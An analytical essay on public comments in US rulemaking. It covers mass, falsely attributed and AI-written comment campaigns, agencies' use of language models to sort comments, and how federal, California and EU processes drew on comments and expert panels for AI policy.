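Balla's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* defines three kinds of comment. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. A computer-generated comment is written by software. The common claim that dockets like this are full of fakes or bots confuses the three. A comment can be all three if a campaign has software write letters and sends them under the names of people who never agreed.

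When an agency is looking for technical facts, a mass comment campaign by real people mostly gives officials more to read. Ten thousand copies of a letter contain the same facts as one copy, though they also show how many people cared enough to sign. False names make that count wrong. They also make technical claims harder to check, because officials can't ask the supposed author how a measurement was made.

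Software can write thousands of comments, each worded differently, so one person's argument can look like the separate work of thousands of people. But real test results are no less useful when an engineer asks a language model to present them in a clear letter.

### Campaigns by real people

Rachel Potter's *More than spam?* (Brookings) examines 359 rules that EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, of which 57 (16%) drew at least one mass-comment campaign. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and their campaigns averaged 14,083 comments, compared with 6,556 for industry's. Industry has far more private contact with EPA, so campaigns are one of the few methods that advocacy groups use more than industry does.

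Most letter campaigns (57%) simply supported the proposal. Industry campaigns discussed a specific part of the rule more often (45%) than advocacy groups' campaigns did (25%). Advocacy groups preferred broad statements such as "I value clean air".

The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* traced comments on federal rules from 2005 to 2020 by looking for shared text. It reports that 100 organisations mobilised over 80% of all the comments. "Astroturf" campaigns, which present a narrow private interest as a popular movement, were rare and nearly always opposed a large campaign by public interest groups.

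EPA answers mass comment campaigns, but they seem to have little effect on its rules. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), reported that the vast majority of campaigns got a response. But EPA cited campaigns at lower rates than other comments, and its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters wanted, especially those requested by campaigns. Balla and colleagues think the law explains this pattern, because agencies have to consider relevant material and form letters contain little of it.

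Judge-Lord objects that this compares the wrong things. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long technical comment while its online organisers collect form letters for the same cause. The form letters are meant to put political weight behind the lawyers' requests, and nobody expects EPA to take wording from them. A fairer test would compare technical comments with and without a campaign behind them.

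Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* tries to measure whether commenters got what they asked for. Judge-Lord and a team of research assistants sorted commenters into 256 coalitions, including organisations lobbying alone, and compared each coalition's requests with the final rule. Scores ran from −2, when the rule moved in the opposite direction, to 2, when the agency did most of what the coalition wanted. The sample included both rules that had drawn a mass-comment campaign and rules on which the same organisations had commented without one.

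Only 11 of the coalitions representing private interests had run a campaign. They scored about 0.4 points higher than those that hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among public interest coalitions, those with a campaign scored about a point lower than those without.

The campaigns probably didn't cause the lower scores. Public interest groups also use campaigns to recruit members and donors, so unlike most companies, they have a reason to run one even when they expect to lose. Much of the negative result came from campaigns against rules proposed under President Trump, which these groups were likely to lose anyway.

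Two of Judge-Lord's cases show that the number of letters can matter little. On the waters rule, 15 environmental groups collected about 944,000 comments supporting a 69-page technical comment from the Natural Resources Defense Council. The groups got some of what they wanted, for a score of 1. On a rule about measuring fine particles in the air, three groups led by Earthjustice sent no form letters and also scored 1.

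Campaigns might affect rules indirectly, through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its Do Not Call rule to limit telemarketing, its officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block the rule. Thousands of people sent comments supporting it, and officials told Judge-Lord that this "scared off" those allies. The next year, Congress passed a law confirming the agency's authority.

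Evidence that this happens regularly is weak. Rules with more mass comments also drew more comments from members of Congress, but controversy could have caused both. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* chapter says that coalitions backed by more members of Congress are more likely to win. But in *Policy Influence*'s statistical model, each additional member was associated with an increase of only 0.008 points in a coalition's score, and the uncertainty was several times larger than the estimate itself.

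Officials can use the number of comments to defend a decision. In 2011, an EPA official told a House committee that over 800,000 people had written in support of a clean air proposal. According to Potter, about two-thirds of those comments came from campaigns.

### The net neutrality docket

Internet providers wanted to supply this kind of political cover in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew a record of more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

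| Who was behind the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went to marketing companies known as lead generators, which were supposed to find people willing to put their names to a comment, usually by asking them alongside offers of rewards such as discounted children's films. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed. One company used data that had been stolen and posted online. One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

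Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. According to Law & Crime, the same three had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns and helped generate over a million comments for rulemakings at EPA, the FCC and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management.

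The FCC repealed the rules despite concerns about the docket, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* recounts. Unusually, its final order cited individual comments by their identification numbers. Cassandra Handan-Nader used these numbers to find about 1,200 matches between comments and the FCC's responses. Spangher and colleagues later used software to find roughly nine times as many additional matches, which the numbers had missed because the FCC often answered groups of commenters without naming them. The matched comments are still a tiny share of the 22 million submitted, although a response to one copy of a form letter also answers every other copy.

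The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the FCC had proposed repeal before any of them arrived. But they made the comment totals useless as a measure of public opinion. Commenters with technical evidence about how providers managed their networks also had to compete with them for the staff's attention.

### Comments written by software

Fake comments on this scale didn't require a language model, but in 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested what one could add. Weiss used GPT-2, an early model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and Weiss later withdrew them. Weiss reported in the journal *Technology Science* that people who tried to tell them apart from human comments did no better than guessing.

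Language models are now cheap and widely available, and people with genuine comments also use them. A model might help an ordinary person write as well as a lobbyist, or it might help the lobbyist more. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had one group of participants write mock comments on a proposed policy with a language model and another group write them without one. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher. But the people who used it did not report understanding the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding, according to Arsenault and Kreps's summary of the work.

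No educational group gained more than the others, so the model did not narrow the gap between them. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter most to less-educated people, if it makes officials take their comments seriously. The experiment compared members of the public only with one another, so it does not show whether the model helps them catch up with a trade association's lawyers, who can also use language models.

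A clear, well-organised comment used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject. The results also suggest that good writing becomes a weaker sign of expertise if a model improves the writing without improving the author's understanding. Officials would do better to look for things that polishing can't supply, such as original data or a repeatable test.

Models that comment without any human input are better at imitating the style of human commenters than at raising the same points. When Spangher and colleagues tested older models on 558 dockets, 65–82% of the models' styles and argument framings also appeared in human comments, but only 18–30% of their specific claims did. People concentrated on a few provisions, while the models spread their claims across nearly the whole proposal. Procedural arguments made up 60% of gpt-5-mini's claims, compared with 16% of people's. Fewer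 than 1% of its claims drew on experience, compared with about 6% of people's.

On a rule about hiring software, comments like these might contain many requests for clearer procedures and few accounts of what happened when an employer used the software. But a claim made only by a model may still be right. The study compared the models' output with what people had written and did not check whether either was right. Current models are much more capable than the ones studied, and one might spot a flaw in a proposed test that every human commenter had missed.

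The best-known recent case involving AI comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regional regulator in California. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson called unusually high, according to Canary Media. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to deliver the comments.

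Staff later contacted a sample of the people named on the comments. At least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message, according to a statement by advocates that CleanTechnica (2026) published. The advocates want prosecutors to investigate. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

It is less clear how much AI wrote. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, says that CiviClick generated the comments, while Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped". The platform may have helped willing residents word their emails, as in an ordinary campaign but with newer software, or it may have written on behalf of people who had never agreed, as the lead generators did in 2017. The three denials suggest that some comments were written without consent, but they can't show how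 many.

False names also remain a problem in cases with no clear link to AI. In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) retirement accounts and found that some were submitted under the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

### Counting and sorting

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments shown on Regulations.gov, the main federal site for submitting them. Commenters who attached a file could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments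 on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the option to enter a number on September 4.

Even with a correct total, officials know little about what the comments contain. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) draw on their experience answering comments as federal officials. They point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider volume, and that a large total can hide the few comments with information that would improve the rule.

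To find those few, agencies first remove duplicates. EPA groups matching comments with software similar to plagiarism detectors, then posts one example with the number of copies, according to Brookings. This saves a lot of reading, but it can lose what people add to a form letter. Suppose 30,000 people send the same letter about AI in hiring, and one of them, a recruiter, adds two paragraphs about a program that rejected everyone with a gap in their employment. Officials may never see those paragraphs if the software treats the letter as a copy, but if they set it to keep every letter with a small difference, they may have to read thousands in which only the greeting changed.

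Language models make duplicate comments harder to detect because a campaign can give each supporter a differently worded letter. Software that looks for shared phrases will miss these duplicates. Comparing the letters' meanings may catch them, but it may also group comments from two engineers who raised the same objection after running separate tests. Their agreement is useful evidence, which the agency would lose by counting the two comments as one.

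At least ten federal agencies also use language models to sort and summarise the remaining comments, according to *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*. The government's security certification for these systems doesn't cover whether they treat commenters fairly.

There is some evidence that AI summaries don't represent all commenters equally well. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, had eight models summarise identical comments attributed to different people. The summaries kept less of the meaning when the comment was attributed to a street vendor than when it was attributed to a financial analyst. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that such summaries can under-represent minority views and can change with the order in which the model receives the contributions.

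A summary of the main themes will probably leave out a technical fact that only one commenter in 10,000 knows. An agency could instead ask a language model to list claims that only one or two people made and that would change the rule if they were true. Engineers could then check the list.

A court could also strike down a rule if the agency missed a significant objection. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions tied to the government's use of AI in rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

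In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States issued a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It discusses measures such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, and software that removes duplicates. It also encourages agencies to be open about how they handle these comments and to say what kinds of comment would help them most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of copies.

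The single comment is a good idea because it preserves the number of supporters and saves officials from sorting the copies. A test for robots may stop a program from submitting comments in bulk, but it won't stop a person from pasting in text that a model wrote. There's no good reason to stop that person if they agree with the text.

Some advocacy groups worried that the Conference would encourage agencies to dismiss real people's comments along with fake ones. In a 2021 statement published by Free Press, they said a draft still risked treating mass comments as disruptive. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform likewise argues that agencies should take large-scale expressions of public opinion more seriously.

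How seriously an agency should take mass comments depends on what it is trying to decide. Thousands of signatures are relevant to what error rate people will accept from a hiring program, but not to its actual error rate.

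## What open calls for comment on AI have produced

In three of its main calls for comment on AI, the federal government asked open questions instead of proposing a rule, so officials had no legal duty to respond to the comments. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications technology, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In 2024, it asked about AI models that anyone can download. In 2025, the White House asked what to put in its AI Action Plan.

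| Subject | Responses | Share from individuals | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability (2023) | About 1,450 | 87% | About 190 |
| Downloadable models (2024) | 326 | 74% | 85 |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | 10,068 | About 93% | About 755 |

The accountability figures come from *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by Imbue, an AI company that had itself commented. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted the responses on downloadable models after removing duplicates. The Action Plan total is the official count from NITRD, the federal office that published the responses. The number from organisations and academics comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

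In the accountability docket, most individuals wrote about how AI might affect people's lives, such as by taking their jobs or spreading deepfakes, while corporations mostly proposed procedures. Twenty of the 52 corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, and only one of those 20, Imbue, opposed the idea. Imbue also complained that many corporate proposals assumed audits or transparency reports would help, without naming the harm they should prevent. Engineers need to know which failure an audit should catch before they can test whether it works.

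### How Tran and colleagues counted evidence

Tran and colleagues have made the broadest measurement of the evidence in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". The 208 results yielded 40 dockets with 13,698 comments, of which they kept the 2,664 they considered substantive.

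Most of the excluded comments were cut because they were shorter than two pages. There were 10,452 of these, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. The filtering also removed files with no readable text, near-identical campaign letters, and every attachment after the first. Businesses became the largest group, with 709 comments, but only because so many individuals' comments had been removed. According to the appendix, one of the main statistical models includes only 26 dockets, so the filtering may have removed every comment from the other 14.

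These rules make the collection manageable, but they probably also remove some useful evidence. An engineer's one-page description of a serious flaw would be excluded. If another engineer attached a test report to a three-page letter, only the letter would count. The loss from attachments is probably small, since only 165 submissions had more than one.

To find the citations, Tran and colleagues gave each comment to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the results against 101 comments in which they had marked 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand. About 80% of what the model extracted matched the human markings, and it found 81% to 90% of what the humans had marked, depending on the type of text.

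The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into four kinds. More than half were to websites, about a fifth to research articles, nearly as many to government sources, and the rest to laws and court cases. Simple rules, such as looking for a ".gov" address, were enough to sort most of them. For 2,714 harder ones, another language model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for the source. They kept the half of its answers it was most confident about, checked 623 of those by hand, and found 620 correct.

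Sorting the commenters was less reliable. A language model assigned each organisation an industry code, and in a test it got 84 out of 100 right. A wrong code can still put an organisation in the right broad group, because a bank miscoded as an insurer is still counted as a business. Errors at any of these stages would distort the comparison between groups mainly if they were more common for one group. This could happen if the model missed footnotes more often than links and one group used more footnotes.

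### Who cites what

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table compares other commenters with businesses at the same length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33–2.08 |
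| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48–0.79 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did.

Universities' lead comes mostly from research articles, which they cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues report this ratio as 7.84 in the text and 8.16 in a chart. The first figure matches their published model, in which the two relevant coefficients, listed in the appendix, add up to 2.059 (e^2.059 ≈ 7.84). The discrepancy hardly matters because the chart's confidence interval runs from 4.56 to 14.60.

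Comparing comments of equal length shows how densely each group cites, but it misses much of the concern about information capture, which works through volume. In the same model, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match a university's count by writing twice as much. Businesses also sent more of the long comments than any other group, so a regulator reading the whole docket could still encounter a lot of business evidence.

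Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did and about twice as many government sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave citing such sources to the associations that represent them. If so, counting only firms' own comments understates the evidence on their side. But trade associations cited research articles at about the same rate as businesses, so this division of labour doesn't explain why universities cited so many more of them.

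A citation count also misses what a firm knows but hasn't published. Suppose a company comments that its hiring program wrongly rejected 3% of qualified applicants in an internal test. The comment scores zero because it cites nothing, though its figure may be the most useful in the docket. A professor's comment on the same program might cite twenty articles about older systems that behave differently. The regulator can look up the professor's sources, but it can verify the company's figure only if it has access to the test.

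Every type of commenter cited preprints, which made up about two-fifths of research citations overall. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter after adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations. Other researchers found that the share of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to a similar level, 40%, in 2024.

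Tran and colleagues found that self-citation was common among all types of commenter and heavily concentrated in a few organisations. They had expected AI businesses to cite their own evidence more than other commenters did, because earlier public health research had found this pattern among food companies. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

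The laboratory that ran a test is often the only one that can report it, so citing one's own work isn't a fault in itself. But a regulator who treats several comments from the same organisation as separate support for a claim may be counting the same research repeatedly.

Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options. They call businesses "issue advocates", who argue for one option. The counts don't support labels this strong, because an advocacy group can cite laws, articles and government reports to support a single policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options each comment supported. They also couldn't measure influence, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation.

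### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's order of January 2025 set the AI Action Plan's aim, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", before anyone commented. The White House science office took comments from February 6 to March 15 and released the plan on July 23. The plan is not binding, but three executive orders issued alongside it bind federal agencies.

The IAPP compared the plan with the responses, concentrating on the 755 or so from organisations and academics.

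| Issue | In the responses | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Very common among organisations | Included |
| Data centres and energy | Common among organisations | Included, with faster permits and weaker environmental rules |
| The government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk | Many organisations wanted to keep or build on it | Kept, but without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
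| Copyright in training data | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Absent |
| A national privacy law | Common among organisations | Absent |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Common among organisations | Only slight nods |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |

The plan also went further than the responses on export controls and the military's role in developing AI. It discouraged state AI laws by telling agencies to consider a state's regulations when awarding some AI funding. That idea had some support among commenters. Just Security, a law and policy publication, listed federal rules overriding state AI laws among the common themes in organisations' submissions.

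*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with Arsenault and Kreps's work, makes a similar comparison. It compares the topics in each group's letters with those in the plan, using software that clusters words by how often they occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about AI's effects on life, while other groups wrote more about developing AI. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

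This match is weak evidence that companies' comments influenced the plan, because the administration had announced its aims in January. Companies may already have shared those aims, or presented their requests to suit them. A better test would be whether the plan contains specific proposals that first appeared in a comment. Comments and the plan can also cover the same topic but disagree, as with the risk framework, which many organisations supported and the plan cut back.

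Industry was less united than the comparison suggests. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and had a language model classify the rest by their attitude to AI. Leading AI laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to want faster development and fewer rules. Older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Hardly any companies argued for safety measures against severe risks, though Anthropic was a notable exception.

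The industry generally favoured minimal regulation, so if one company exaggerated the cost of a safety test, its competitors had little reason to correct it.

Carvão and colleagues also report a wide gap between industry and "civil society", but their second category is hard to interpret. Thousands of individuals make up most of it, but it also includes universities, governments, trade associations (even those that lobby for technology companies) and big companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Two language models assigned the same institution type to about 99% of the comments used to compare them, but that shows only that they applied the same definitions.

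People chose whether to respond, and campaigns encouraged some of them to do so, so the responses can't be the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, probably from this docket, in which an animation artist and a small-business owner object to copyright exceptions for AI companies.

The White House asked for "priority actions", and people mostly sent lists of what they wanted. An agency that wants technical facts needs to ask about something specialists can measure.

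### A narrower question about downloadable models

NTIA's 2024 request for comment came closer to this. President Biden had asked for advice on whether the government should restrict the release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Some companies release them, while others let the public use a model only through a website or a controlled connection. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards.

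NTIA's notice contained 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. The software company Databricks was one of a small number that answered them all. NTIA counted 332 comments, including some duplicates, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It based its findings "in large part" on those comments and on other consultation, including two public events.

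Specialists helped to settle how NTIA would measure the danger of releasing a model's weights. Many commenters told the agency to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Releasing a model that can help someone write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine or a closed model would help just as much. NTIA adopted this approach, and an endnote quotes 17 commenters in support, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, university researchers and the US Chamber of Commerce.

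The 17 are less independent than they look. The idea had recently appeared in a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which at least one of the 17 cited, and a group of civil society organisations had promoted it in a joint letter. Several of the companies also had a stake in keeping releases legal, and a standard that subtracts existing risks makes a new release look safer. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

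The comments may also have confirmed NTIA's focus on marginal risk rather than introduced it. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech on March 21, 2024, that the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. The comment period ran until March 27, and at least one comment, from Databricks, was dated that day.

Commenters also estimated how long downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones. This lag matters because the abilities of closed models can give the government advance warning of what anyone will soon be able to download.

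| Commenter | Estimated delay, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 to 12 months |
| Stability AI | 8 to 10 months to match GPT-3.5, compared with about 28 for GPT-2 |
| Databricks | Not far behind, and perhaps getting closer |
| EleutherAI | Hard to predict, because it depends on funding |
| Meta | No general estimate is possible |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake, because the commenters compared different models on different tasks. Stability AI, which releases downloadable models, has an interest in the answer, but its estimate is one of the easiest to check because it named the models it compared, so someone with no stake in the outcome could repeat the comparison.

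NTIA wrote that similar abilities would probably reach downloadable models "within months or years", a wide range that covers every estimate. It also recommended that the government measure this delay. Another commenter, the research centre CSET, thought that asking developers might be the best way to learn about future delays, but noted that they might be neither willing nor obliged to answer.

Some comments supplied a single useful fact. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, a downloadable model that works with DNA, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that anyone who downloads a model's weights can add a dangerous ability that the developer left out. NTIA quoted this example in its notes on biological design tools. Anyone who follows the field could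 have supplied it, but without an open call, an official would have had to know whom to ask.

The federal cybersecurity agency sent a response in May, after the deadline. It distinguished deliberate misuse of a model from flaws that the organisation using the model doesn't want, and said that safer design could reduce those flaws. NTIA made the same distinction in its report. This specialist input came from another part of the government, which NTIA could have consulted without an open call.

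NTIA decided that the evidence did not justify restricting releases, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended collecting better evidence and watching for signs of danger. The comments had given it a way to frame the question and some initial estimates, but no measurement good enough to settle the policy.

### Whether governments answered

Aaronson judged the same docket a failure, comparing it to talking to a brick wall, partly because of who took part. NTIA announced the request in speeches at Washington policy organisations and in the Federal Register, and most respondents had a direct stake in the subject. Most of them supported downloadable models. In a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23% wanted companies to make the code of powerful AI models public, 47% were opposed and 30% didn't know. The poll question described arguments on both sides, so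 different wording might have changed the figures, but the docket clearly can't be treated as a measure of public opinion.

NTIA named and quoted many of the commenters in its report's endnotes, so Aaronson's further claim that the report included no details of the public response is wrong. Individuals had sent three-quarters of the comments, but the commenters quoted on marginal risk and on the delay between models were all organisations or groups of researchers. NTIA used what specialists sent without showing most other people what it had done with their views. Aaronson tried to ask the staff about this, but they cancelled the meeting.

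Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this request with one in Colombia and one in Australia.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Downloadable models | A draft national AI roadmap | A discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Time to comment | 5 weeks | 9 days | About 2 months |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
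| Government's next document | A report, 4 months later | The final roadmap, 6 days later | An interim response, 5 months later |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before comments opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the responses and used relevant ones. The staff could have read 73 responses in six days, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry had consulted academics and industry leaders before it published the draft, so it may already have made the important choices with invited experts.

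Australia has the smallest population of the three but received the most responses. It also held public meetings, including an online town hall with 345 participants. During the comment period, an official inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated system that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The news coverage may have led more people to respond, regardless of how the government publicised the call.

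In its interim response, the Australian government summarized the comments and explained what it planned to do about them. Aaronson and Moreno describe the response as taking up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others. They nevertheless rate all three countries as having acknowledged comments without changing policy because of them. This seems harsh on Australia, whose government explained how the comments from its open call had led it to invite a temporary panel of experts to help design safeguards for AI.

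## Expert panels that governments have convened on AI

Australia's government invited its experts after an open call. California's governor chose the experts first, then let everyone else comment on their draft.

### California's working group

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The same day, he asked three people to help work out what the state should do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Li had campaigned against the bill and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

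The three wrote with scholars from their own institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors: 14 from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. The list gives Li's affiliation as Stanford and doesn't mention the start-up. Another 24 people reviewed the draft before the public saw it. Ten worked at Berkeley, and none gave an AI company as their affiliation.

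The Joint California Policy Working Group had planned from the start to take written comments from anyone, according to its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). It published its draft on March 18, 2025, and accepted comments until April 8, as Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025) reported. Nearly all of the more than 60 submissions came from academia, industry and civil society, each of which sent at least a quarter of the total.

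That mix differs greatly from the responses on the AI Action Plan, most of which came from individuals. The group had asked for comments on a long technical draft through a form aimed at experts, which probably put off most people who only wanted to say how they felt about AI.

No law required the authors to answer the comments, but they summarised the main criticisms and listed what they had changed.

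| Subject | What commenters wrote | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of risk | Recent developments had overtaken the draft | Added several paragraphs of new evidence |
| Whistleblowers | The draft should say more about protecting them | Mentioned protection for people who aren't employees |
| Reports of harmful incidents | Key terms had no precise definitions | Put more weight on starting with a narrow definition |
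| Rules triggered by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model | Some called such triggers necessary, while others wanted a firmer rejection | Strengthened the case against relying on compute alone |
| Comparison with tobacco and fossil fuel companies | AI companies are more open and cooperative | Kept the tobacco comparison |

The last two rows show that the authors did more than find a midpoint between opposing comments. But they summarised the comments without naming who sent them, as the form had promised, so outsiders can't check whose requests succeeded. They attributed the revisions to their own further review and the pace of change in the field as well as to the feedback, so some of the new evidence might have been added even if nobody had commented.

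### From the report to the law

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, introduced another in January 2025, before the group had published anything. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) at first did little more than state that lawmakers intended to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and might use the group's findings. Newsom signed the final version of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Its opening findings state that the group recommended "sound principles".

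The law adopts only "some" of the recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The closest match is in incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents and members of the public may do so. Both documents also include whistleblower protection, but SB 1047 already had it, so its inclusion in the new law is little evidence of the group's influence.

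Lawmakers did not follow the experts on other points. Bommasani and colleagues had called outside evaluation a key way to make developers more transparent, but lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The committee says this was one of several changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, just after the group had added a reference to protecting people who aren't employees.

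The rules on which companies the law covers are even further from the advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned against using training compute alone, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability needs. They also warned against general measures of a company's size, because small firms can build powerful models. SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest duties to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. However, the group had also urged lawmakers to make their thresholds easy to update, and the law does require a state department to recommend better definitions every year.

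The group's technical advice thus had less influence on the law than its credit in the findings suggests. Its political effect may have been larger. Newsom had rejected the first bill for lacking an empirical basis, and an expert report gave him a reason to sign a second one. But the second bill, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls "a pared-down successor", was also much weaker, and that alone could explain why he signed it.

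### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, convened an invited expert group on AI well before California did. In 2018 it appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines the following April. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the press that it had only four ethicists and was dominated by industry. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and wrote that industry members had insisted on removing the term. This is one disappointed member's account, but campaigners made similar complaints about the Commission's next big attempt to gather expert input.

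The EU's AI Act places broad legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Lawmakers turned to a code because the usual bodies that write technical standards would have taken too long, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act allowed the Commission's AI Office to involve outsiders in the drafting but didn't require it to, as the European Parliament's research service explains (EPRS, 2025).

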